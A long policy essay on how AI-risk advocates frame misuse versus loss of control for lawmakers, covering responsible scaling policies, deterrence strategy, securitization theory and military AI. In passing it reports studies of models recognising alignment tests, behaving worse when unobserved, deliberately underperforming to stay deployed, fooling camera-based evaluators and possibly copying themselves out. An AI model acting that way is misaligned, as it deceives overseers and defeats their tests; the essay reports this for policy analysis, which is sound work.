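The last advantage of leading with misuse is that people who disagree about AI can agree about terrorists. Karnofsky makes this point about his commitments, which someone who expects the dangerous ability next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can both sign, because the demanding part takes effect only if the ability arrives. Amodei's 2026 essay adds a harsher reason. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the most prominent, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and demanding extreme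 measures without evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. If he is right, talk of extinction was doing harm as well as failing to persuade.

That is his interpretation of events, and the essay also contains evidence that complicates it. He wrote that by 2025 the opportunities of AI were driving political decisions more than its risks, and that some American policymakers denied there were any risks. The sober warnings about biology had not prevented this. What lawmakers said and did can show whether those warnings at least drew more attention than warnings about loss of control.

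### From testimony to company policy

Anthropic put the practice argument into effect in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for its own models. The company's chief science officer presented it that December at the Senate's closed forum on doomsday scenarios. According to Kaplan (2023), *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, the policy covered two sources of catastrophe: deliberate misuse, such as terrorists making bioweapons, and models that cause destruction by acting autonomously against their designers' intentions. Its structure followed the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company would have to meet stricter standards as its models became more capable, and pause training if its safety work fell behind.

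Kaplan called such policies "a valuable prototype and test case" for regulation. In 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which companies and others would spend one or two years publishing commitments and learning what worked. Auditors and standards bodies would then become more involved, and legislators could write rules based on methods that had proved practical. He did not think voluntary promises would be enough, and wrote that developers should ultimately face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves.

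Amodei and Kaplan are founders of Anthropic. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to its president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is convenient for a developer to argue for starting with rules that let development continue. But Amodei had told the Senate that rigorous standards might have to slow the whole industry. Other writers reached a similar position out of concern for national security.

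### Terrorists, rivals and runaway machines in one strategy

The fullest version came in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argued that the most effective way to deal with AI was to view it "through a national security lens", and named three threats to a country's security: rival states, terrorists and loss of control of AI.

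A defence ministry could thus worry about loss of control without studying misalignment. Suppose one state races to build a superintelligence. It can dominate its rivals if it succeeds and keeps control, and it endangers them as well as itself if it loses control. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project, which they could do by hacking it, bribing insiders to corrupt the training or, in the extreme, attacking the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

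They paired this deterrence with two other policies. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips, stolen models and dangerous assistance away from terrorists, much as governments restrict uranium. Competitiveness would include making chips at home and writing laws for AI agents. They divided the problem of loss of control among the three policies. Nonproliferation would address people who deliberately set harmful agents loose, and competitiveness would address the gradual surrender of decisions to machines. Deterrence would address the route they considered most dangerous, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next.

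Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated that route with simple numbers. If one AI could do world-class research at 100 times human speed, a company could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They thought that people who pursued such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. The strategy is much blunter about this danger than Amodei's testimony. It shows that a security argument can include the more frightening danger, although relying on threats of sabotage creates other dangers, which critics of the arms race have emphasized.

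In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argued that the American government would have to assess two kinds of threat: what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, and the loss of control of a misaligned, highly capable model. It recommended that the same institution or institutions lead the most sensitive work on both, and praised the British and American AI safety institutes for making a start. It took no position on how soon machines would match people. Jason Matheny, who co-wrote it, had left loss of control out of his list of proposals to the Senate in March 2023. His co-authorship shows that an official-minded audience could now hear about both threats from the same people, though it doesn't show that warnings about weapons led anyone to take up loss of control.

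Misuse and runaway AI do not fit equally well into the same analysis, however. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing for policymakers from the Federation of American Scientists, uses a standard security formula in which risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat means who acts and why, and the briefing's examples range from governments to terrorist groups. A runaway system fits awkwardly because an analyst would have to list the AI itself as the actor. The briefing allows for this by advising officials to ask whether a proposal concerns people, people working with AI, or autonomous systems.

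Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think governments can more easily understand concentrated power than alignment as a reason to cooperate. A head of state can fear a rival or a company with unmatched AI without understanding machine learning. In his essay, Amodei worries more about large organisations seizing power than about small groups causing destruction, but terrorism gives him some hope of a global agreement. He doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biology, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Fear of a rival's power can also make a government race to develop AI. And measures against terrorists do little to restrain a company's leaders or a government that takes over its models, because they can use a version without the safeguards.

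### Which measures guard against both dangers

The practice argument depends on its last step, that measures adopted because of misuse also protect against loss of control. Karnofsky supports this step in general terms, writing that many threats call for similar protections, which may help even with risks nobody has thought of yet. We can test the claim against seven common proposals.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
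|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Strong. It can reveal dangerous help before the public has access. | Partial. It can measure skills such as self-copying, but a model may behave better when it notices a test. |
| Security of model weights | Strong. A thief who has the model can remove its safeguards. | Partial. The same barriers make it harder for a model to copy itself out, but not to do harm with access it already has. |
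| Incident reporting | Useful. One company's attacker is a warning to the others. | Useful, if companies must also report bad behaviour that no user asked for. |
| User screening | Strong. It keeps risky abilities from anonymous users. | Slight. It stops only a person who wants to set a system loose. |
| Refusal training | Strong against ordinary users, weaker against skilled ones and useless after theft. | Slight. It governs what the model does for users, not what it does unprompted. |
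| Oversight of models used inside the developer | Partial. It can catch an employee or intruder who abuses an unrestricted model. | Strong. It covers the systems with the most access, including those that help to build their successors. |
| Limits on training | Strong. Nobody can misuse a model that nobody has trained. | Strong, for the same reason, and it works even when nobody can recognise a misaligned system. |

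The best example for the practice argument is the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so a government worried about terrorists has good reason to protect them. The same locks and access rules would also hinder a model trying to copy itself to outside computers. Defences against disloyal staff also apply to a model that works as a programmer inside the company, because it has access to company systems much as an employee does. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy, it planned to keep central records of its important development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

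How well model weights need to be secured depends on the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues would secure them against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders, but not against the most capable states. They thought the stricter standard would take years to meet and drive out the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. But a superhuman system trying to escape might be at least as skilled as a state's hackers, so security designed to stop terrorists could be too weak to contain it.

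Methods for testing whether a model can help with a weapon do not fully carry over to testing how it behaves. Weapons testers try to get a model's best performance, but a model that performs at its best in a test of behaviour might only know how to look trustworthy. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its alignment tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. He concluded that pre-release testing was "not firm ground to stand on". In his 2023 testimony, he had proposed testing whether systems could escape control as a natural extension of testing for weapons, without mentioning this difficulty.

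A rule that requires tests only at release would also come too late for one kind of accident. A developer may use a model for months on its own code and experiments before releasing it. A misaligned model could do damage during those months, whereas a terrorist usually has to wait for the release or steal the model. Amodei also asked for tests during training, which would help.

The practice argument is weakest for user screening and refusal training. A company that checks whether a customer is really a virologist learns nothing about the model's aims. Anthropic added filters to stop bioweapon requests, and in some models they take up nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. These filters look for dangerous biology and would miss a model that quietly sabotaged its owner's software. The techniques overlap somewhat, since developers reward and penalise a model's answers both to make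 it refuse harmful requests and to give it better aims. But Hendrycks and colleagues compared this training to teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board, and warned that it might work only on the surface.

Limits on training would work against both misuse and loss of control, but misuse gives officials less reason to demand them. An official who fears terrorists can let a developer build a powerful model, secure it and sell filtered access. The official might instead ask developers to leave weapons-related material out of the training data. That would help only against misuse and, as Karnofsky points out, might weaken a model's general grasp of chemistry and biology. Hendrycks and colleagues feared loss of control but still rejected a moratorium. They argued that armed forces want the same hazardous abilities that would trigger a halt, and that no state could verify that the others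 had stopped. Kaplan's conditional pause was a compromise, but it bound only Anthropic.

Measures against misuse therefore overlap only partly with measures against loss of control. Fear of terrorists gives officials good reason to ask for weight security and testing, which help somewhat against loss of control, and equally good reason to ask for screening and refusals, which hardly help. It gives them much less reason to ask what a developer does with its own models before release, and they would have to hear about loss of control to know that this question is important.

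### How the practice went

In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its two and a half years under the policy. Because the company was judging its own work, its admissions of failure deserve more trust than its claims of success, but the successes are substantial. The requirement to protect against chemical and biological weapons had pushed it to build better filters, which it activated in May 2025. Within months of the policy's publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require large developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic thought the voluntary policies had helped shape those rules. Companies and governments could also apply the resulting habits and documents to loss of control.

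The evidence, however, had not produced agreement. Anthropic had hoped that once a model reached a dangerous level, it could use proof of this to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead its models reached what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study was finished, more powerful models were available. Warning signs of misalignment are likely to be harder to agree on, since misuse has a known culprit and a well-understood test and still produced this much doubt.

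Anthropic also found that it could not carry out all its plans alone. It could afford protections against attackers with modest resources. But it cited a RAND report that described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community. In response, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still begins with recommendations for the industry. The company reported in February that safety had yet to gain real traction in the federal government, where competitiveness and growth had become the priorities.

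A sharper criticism concerns warning signs that have already appeared. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the promises a cautious person would have written in 2020, which might have included a pause once AI appeared to deceive people, broke out of containment in a toy example or showed some ability to act as an agent. All of this has since happened, and development has continued. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody made those promises and triggers are easy to choose in hindsight. Karnofsky had also warned that early thresholds might come to look ill-conceived. Even so, the comparison exposes a weakness in learning by practice, because people may get used to each warning sign and move the threshold to the next one.

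Practice also depends on being able to fail and try again. A government can investigate a foiled attack, and it would normally survive even a terrible one and could then improve its defences. Hendrycks and colleagues thought AI systems rapidly improving one another might leave "only one chance", because people who lost control could not go back to a safer version. Nor could anyone rehearse the later stages of that process without risking the disaster.

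Leading with misuse also takes time. In 2023 Amodei treated loss of control as the later danger, though perhaps not much later. In his 2026 essay, he listed AI systems acting on their own aims first among the dangers, and said that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away.

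## The case for stating the danger of losing control openly

Akash Wasil held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction he had helped to draft. He usually mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list of threats and rarely made it his main point. In Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a conversation published on the forum LessWrong, he said he would probably emphasize it more if he were doing it again.

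Wasil called the alternative "high-directness advocacy", in which advocates try mainly to convey what they believe. Other advocates try mainly to convey beliefs that their audience will receive well. Both may say only what they think is true, so the dispute is largely about emphasis. Wasil was surprised at how strongly the culture among AI safety people in Washington discouraged directness, though he accepted that some of them would lose influence if they were fully direct.

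Two organisations built their work around directness. The Center for AI Policy, which Wasil helped in its early stages, set out to "directly and openly" urge Congress to pass strong safety laws, as its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in a 2025 appeal for funds. ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain and the United States, tells lawmakers that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks them to prohibit it. ControlAI combines this direct message with the language of security, describing superintelligence as a source of "global and national security risks".

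In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that advocates should ask whether they have plainly named the key issue and how dire they think it is. People who fear superintelligence fail this test if they say only that everyone can agree terrorists should not get bioweapons from AI. The test concerns content rather than tone, and Soares thinks an advocate can politely tell a senator that they may disagree and still work together. Amodei's 2023 testimony is a borderline case, because he named the danger to humanity in writing but passed over it quickly when he spoke.

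### Whose model is the hazard

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), objected that the institute would now confine itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as cyberattacks and fraud. The Center compared focusing only on misuse to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

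When officials worry about misuse, the developer has a reassuring role, because the danger comes from outside and the developer checks customers, blocks requests and guards the model against thieves. Officials then ask about access. If they worry about loss of control, the danger is the developer's own product, which honest customers do not make safe. They have to ask whether the developer understands what it has built, and perhaps whether it should be building it at all. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer questions about access.

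Officials who fear misuse do check AI models for some faults, and Amodei asked for compulsory testing. But a weapons test measures what a model would enable a person to do. The Center for AI Policy was also worried about models that malfunction while running water systems, electricity grids or weapons, even when nobody misuses them.

### If the evidence of misuse weakens

An official who supports testing because AI will help terrorists make viruses has a reason to withdraw that support if experiments show that AI helps them little. Officials could check Amodei's forecast after two to three years, and Anthropic later admitted that the results were ambiguous.

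Support for supervising AI developers could also fade if other defenses against misuse improved. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on developing customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. If such checks worked well, they would stop some attackers no matter what a chatbot had told them. An official could then reasonably conclude that AI developers needed less supervision, although a misaligned model would be just as dangerous as before.

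The evidence for loss of control could weaken too, since much of it comes from staged experiments. This argument therefore favours giving officials both misuse and loss of control as reasons for concern, rather than either alone.

### What officials may conclude later

Soares thinks that advocates who talk only about biological risk lose credibility they will need later, and that they may exasperate an official when they return the next year to say that everyone could die. Similarly, Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that advocates who change their message to please a party or a person lose that person's trust, because the inconsistency becomes obvious. Officials can also look up what people have written, as Senator Blumenthal had done before he questioned Altman.

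Connor Leahy and Gabe, who both later worked on ControlAI's campaign, argued in 2023 that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention. They were criticising people who publicly praised responsible scaling policies but privately thought a saner world would stop work on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most tasks). Leahy and Gabe said that because of this silence, others kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. The silence therefore made people who openly called for a stop look more eccentric.

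A reader replied that "lying" was a loaded word and that people may honestly advocate a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15, as long as they do not misrepresent their preference elsewhere. This is a good defence of compromise on policy, but a weaker one of an advocate who lets an official believe that bioweapons are the worst danger the advocate has in mind.

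### Whether a vague warning makes a vague law

Soares had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, to be much more explicit about extinction. He describes the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, though it would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators weakened it before passing it in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks the bill looked suspicious because it was not open about extinction, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask only for annual reports. He cites remarks by Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who spoke of AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, as signs that politicians had not understood its purpose.

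A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded the opposite, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares accepts that the episode fits both views. Another critic asked which opponents a blunter bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the mild one. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill shaped around the threat of extinction, not the same bill with more restrictions. He recalled expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate.

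But talking about misuse does not necessarily make laws vague. In April 2024 Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a framework that became a bill that December. According to Green-Lowe, the bill dealt narrowly with misuse related to weapons of mass destruction and did not address misaligned AI. The complaint about vagueness applies better to advocates who fear one catastrophe but ask for a law against catastrophes in general.

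### The half-hour meeting

Green-Lowe's group met with most of the congressional staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for 30 minutes each time. Wasil thought a staffer had about a hundred priorities. Advocates who spend the half hour explaining why a machine might resist being switched off may leave without asking for anything. Staff often asked Wasil if he had draft legislation, and he had none. A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A parliamentarian can act on a bill about DNA orders immediately, whereas prohibiting superintelligence would require an international agreement.

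Supporters of directness reply that time is too short to spend on a lesser worry. In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, published in February 2026, Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, argued that lawmakers mainly lack information. He wrote that most have never heard the case about superintelligence, and that once they have, they naturally care about staying alive. He therefore thinks many think tanks worry too much about respectability. After the parliamentarian's interruption, García Martínez began to raise practical next steps earlier but did not change the warning. ControlAI also kept the word "extinction" in its campaign statement, although the staffers and MPs who first saw it predicted that nobody would sign. More than a hundred parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, though a signature commits a lawmaker to little.

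Advocates may also underestimate how worried officials already are. Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official answered that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The story concerns one unnamed official and comes from a campaigner with a book to promote, but it shows how a cautious message can be milder than what its audience already believes.

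A more basic reply is that many people in Washington sincerely worry about bioweapons. Green-Lowe listed them first among his organisation's three main concerns, ahead of runaway improvement in AI and people's gradual loss of power to machines. By Wasil's definition, people who fear bioweapons most are being direct when they start with bioweapons. Soares suspects that many people who start there do so because they think the subject will be well received, and would start with something else if everyone already thought the race to superintelligence suicidal. He offers no way to check this guess about their motives. The case for directness is strongest against people who say in private that loss of control worries them more than bioweapons do.

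A sincere message may also be complicated. One commenter on Soares's essay, who contrasted himself with people nearly certain of disaster, wrote that he could not honestly tell officials simply to stop AI development, because some ways of stopping it would make the future worse. He compared such a demand to Iranian leftists' confidence that the Shah's regime had to end.

Opening with extinction may also work poorly with the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, cites a trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. The essay still praises ControlAI's approach to parliamentarians. It advises leading with different harms for different audiences. This could conflict with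 García Martínez's rule about consistency, unless advocates change only the order and still tell everyone what they fear most.

### Misalignment in terms a defence official knows

Advocates can also explain misalignment through problems that security officials already handle. *Off Target*, by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, introduces the subject with the Patriot missile system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, published it in March 2026. In 1991 a timing error in the Patriot's software let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. Such failures led to decades of investment in testing, which works reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules. They cannot do this with a neural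 network, which learns its behaviour from data.

CNAS then explained why misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability. Better technology usually helps an unreliable targeting system, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, better technology may only make it better at finding them. Tests may not reveal the fault, as the coin experiment showed. In another experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic arm to grasp an object. The people judging it watched through a camera, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

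Defence officials already worry that an enemy might corrupt their systems. CNAS pointed out that many of the same tools can detect both corrupted and misaligned models. But misalignment can arise during ordinary training, without any enemy involved, and it may get worse as the model becomes more capable. Military work also makes alignment harder. Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need systems that keep secrets, deceive opponents and support the use of force only when someone with authority permits it.

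The Defense Department declared in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS accepted the urgency but argued that lack of trust would increasingly limit military AI more than lack of ability would. The most valuable uses require giving a system more data and more freedom to act, which a commander cannot sensibly do without confidence in the system's aims. On this view, alignment helps a country use AI sooner.

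CNAS recommended that agencies run exercises in which people play a model working against its operators, with the same access to email and code that the model would have, and look for ways to do harm undetected. It also advised agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model could check another's. And it warned them against penalising models whose written reasoning reveals an intention to deceive, since this might encourage developers to train models to hide such reasoning. These measures treat the model itself as a possible hazard, which the Center for AI Policy thought a focus on misuse left out.

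Because this approach appeals to an official as a buyer of AI, it gives the official a reason to demand trustworthy systems and then to give those systems more power, but little reason to ask whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Advocates who think nobody can yet build one safely would still be leaving out their main point and failing Soares's test.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives a plainer introduction in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Its author, Carter Musheno, writes that policymakers increasingly understand misuse but know less about misalignment, which he places on a spectrum. At one end are ordinary errors, such as a chatbot advising someone to walk to a car wash to avoid traffic. Next come models that break rules or deceive people to reach a goal. At the far end would be a lasting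 aim incompatible with human control, which no study has shown in a released model.

Musheno puts the worst current cases in the middle of this range. In one experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model taking a chemistry test read a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well, and it deliberately got some answers wrong. The spectrum lets an official take this result seriously, despite the artificial test, without believing that the model hates anyone. Musheno also suggests familiar precautions, such as limiting what a system can access, recording its actions and requiring human approval for important decisions.

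### Ngo's misaligned coalition

Richard Ngo would do away with the choice between the two messages. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* extends his technical argument against separating misuse from misalignment. Finding a model that might suddenly turn against its developers is much the same problem as finding a hidden trigger planted by a saboteur. Likewise, a secret message from one AI that makes another misbehave resembles a person's prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

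Ngo's argument about governance starts from bioweapons. Advocates usually discuss terrorists, but he noted that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. Against terrorists, a government might want to keep powerful models out of public hands. Against a hostile state that already has such models, it might want to release them so that more people can work on defences. Using the word "misuse" for both cases hides this difference.

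Ngo proposed that officials should instead think about a "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. It could be a terrorist group or a company that breaks the law. Officials would ask how large the coalition was, and would usually not need to know whether a person or a machine was in charge. People who fear small groups tend to worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about too few people controlling it. Ngo suspected that Democrats leaned towards the first worry and Republicans towards the second, and he wanted a common frame before the field split along party lines.

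The idea removes the bias in favour of the developer, because a company can be part of the coalition. It also suits security analysts, who are used to assessing hostile groups without knowing exactly who leads them. But officials would have to decide what counts as illegitimate, which is hardest when the suspect is their own government. The definition also omits accidents in which nobody seeks power. For example, the targeting system that CNAS imagined, which has learned to aim at the wrong things, could kill many people without belonging to any coalition.

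## The case against treating AI as a national-security problem

Some critics object to treating AI as a security matter at all, because they fear that a government that sees AI mainly as a contest with China will hurry. Building faster would then look like the cautious course, and anyone who asked for a pause would seem to be helping the enemy. Other critics accept the security label but want advocates to speak openly about loss of control as well.

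### How an issue becomes a security issue

These critics draw on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory explains why governments treat some dangers as matters of survival and leave others to ordinary politics. It holds that someone has to persuade others that a danger threatens survival, and that the size of the danger does not by itself determine how governments treat it.

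The process begins when a speaker with enough standing to be heard, such as a minister, a general or a prominent scientist, declares a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the state. The speaker then asks for measures that normal rules would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency powers or war. Finally, the audience has to agree. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory, quotes Buzan and his co-authors as writing that an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

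By this standard, Amodei's July 2023 testimony was at most a partial attempt. He described a grave threat to the country but mostly asked for tests and audits like those governments already require for cars and aircraft. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) draw a similar line in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They consider it normal politics to make developers report their training runs and test results, as drug companies and aircraft makers do. A system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain ability would probably need securitization first.

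The theory is vague about how to tell whether an audience has agreed. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair won a vote in Parliament without winning over the British public. Some researchers treat a policy change as the sign of success, but policies change for many reasons. A critic who blames AI safety advocates for an arms race has to show that officials acted because of what the advocates told them.

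### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, used the theory in his doctoral dissertation to ask why states so rarely act together against dangers to everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract. Sears argued that great powers can see a dangerous technology in two competing ways. They can see it as a threat to humanity that requires them to restrain themselves together, or as a threat to the nation if a rival gets it, in which case they must get it first. When leaders take the second view, they fear the rival more than the end of humanity, and cooperation fails. Sears thought that which view prevailed depended on the stability of the balance of power, the influence of domestic groups and the beliefs of the leaders.

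One of his three main cases was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that scientists and policymakers began to work on the problem in 1944 and that even radical schemes could win broad support. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in operation. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

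A different message in Washington probably would not have saved the plan for international control. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears's work. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, its author's summary for an online forum, argues that Truman was only half persuaded of the idea and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right, rivalry did at least as much to make the national account prevail as that account did to cause the rivalry. The summary does support Sears on timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was, and by the time they agreed, governments had come to depend on it.

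Sears also studied the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated between 1968 and 1972. This case counts against the view that national-security reasoning always does harm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up their biological weapons programmes for the sake of their own security, and only then negotiated a treaty. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and its decision to give them up made everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the same could happen with AI, because a government that makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models away from terrorists. They conclude that whom officials want to protect matters less than what they think the threat is and which measures they choose.

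This rule is better than a general suspicion of security language. It predicts that fear of bioweapons will often produce measures that help other countries, whereas fear of losing a race will produce more spending, less caution and weaker agreements. By this rule, the misuse framing is less objectionable than the national-security framing, although advocates often used the two together.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question Sears's hopes for the version of security he preferred and ask whether it would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Even if emergency measures were taken on behalf of the whole species, powerful states could still decide what those measures were.

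### Aschenbrenner's race

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman systems, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that treats superintelligence throughout as a national-security matter. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he compared the coming military gap to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would compress decades of weapons development into a few years.

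He did not expect the United States to keep such a lead without effort. Chinese firms could already make chips good enough to train AI models, he wrote, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal American methods, because the laboratories guarded them badly.

Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously, and argued for racing partly on safety grounds. He expected a dangerous period in which AI systems would rapidly improve one another, and thought developers might need to stop for six months during it to check that they could still trust their systems. He thought a country could pause that long if it was two years ahead, but not if it was two months ahead. He called a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that understood the danger of AI would also understand how much it could gain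 from it, and either side could break out of an agreement too easily. He therefore concluded that America had to build a lead and be ready to give up part of it for safety.

Within weeks, a critic who applied Sears's theory to the series counted 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity. Of Aschenbrenner's seven uses of "existential", three concerned the race with China and only one clearly concerned AI's risk to humanity. Word counts are crude, and he did discuss the loss of control at length. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who examined 25 American texts about AI and security, also classed his work with those that present a rival state as the threat. Most of the scientists' statements in their sample instead presented AI as a danger to everyone.

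The critic's main objection was that the argument helps to create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner said that the United States could not pause because China would overtake it. He gave little attention to whether China would agree to pause, or whether either government would spend the enormous sums he forecast without being persuaded that its survival was at stake. Once officials believe that it is, they treat speed as a safety measure, because every month of delay seems to bring defeat closer. They also have to guess how far ahead they are, and they have reasons to guess low. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out not to exist. The Manhattan Project, which was meant to beat Germany to the bomb, continued after Germany had surrendered.

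The weak point in the plan to build a lead and then use it to slow down is that a government has to treat the race as a matter of survival, then stop treating it that way at the moment of greatest tension. Aschenbrenner did not explain what would make officials change their minds. He might answer that they would slow down if they saw their own systems misbehaving. That is possible, but warning signs have so far been ambiguous.

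A further difficulty is his claim that superintelligence could let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. If so, a rival that saw it coming would have a strong reason to attack first, the danger that *Superintelligence Strategy* tried to turn into a system of deterrence. The critic drew the hopeful conclusion that two states unsure of winning such a race might both prefer to stay out of it.

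An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, questioned Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that machines would match people at most knowledge work as soon as 2027, and argued that a longer timetable would remove the need for a desperate race. It also noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. His interest in the fund is a reason to check his argument, but not to dismiss it. The rapid progress of AI since 2024 has weakened the objection to his timetable.

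### Lower standards for military AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the power of large technology companies, makes a separate argument. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (April 2025) argued that talk of an arms race and of "existential" risk had allowed AI developers to replace strict safety standards with looser ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism".

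They contrast it with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, helped invent modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought engineers should calculate how likely a technology was to kill people, and society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level people accept in everyday life.

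Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI developers now do both jobs. In established safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers instead use the term for general promises, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without stating a probability or defining the catastrophe. The strictest standard level for safety equipment allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed. A general test of an AI model's abilities cannot establish a limit like this, just as nobody certifies a "generic" aircraft for every purpose.

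Khlaaf and Myers West see the results in defence. A Pentagon task force on this kind of AI ended by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", with few details of how the unit would test systems. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend them for operational use. Khlaaf and Myers West also think that vague talk of safety made the whole subject easier to dismiss. Vice President Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, yet in the same passage he called for reliable power plants, which depend on safety engineering.

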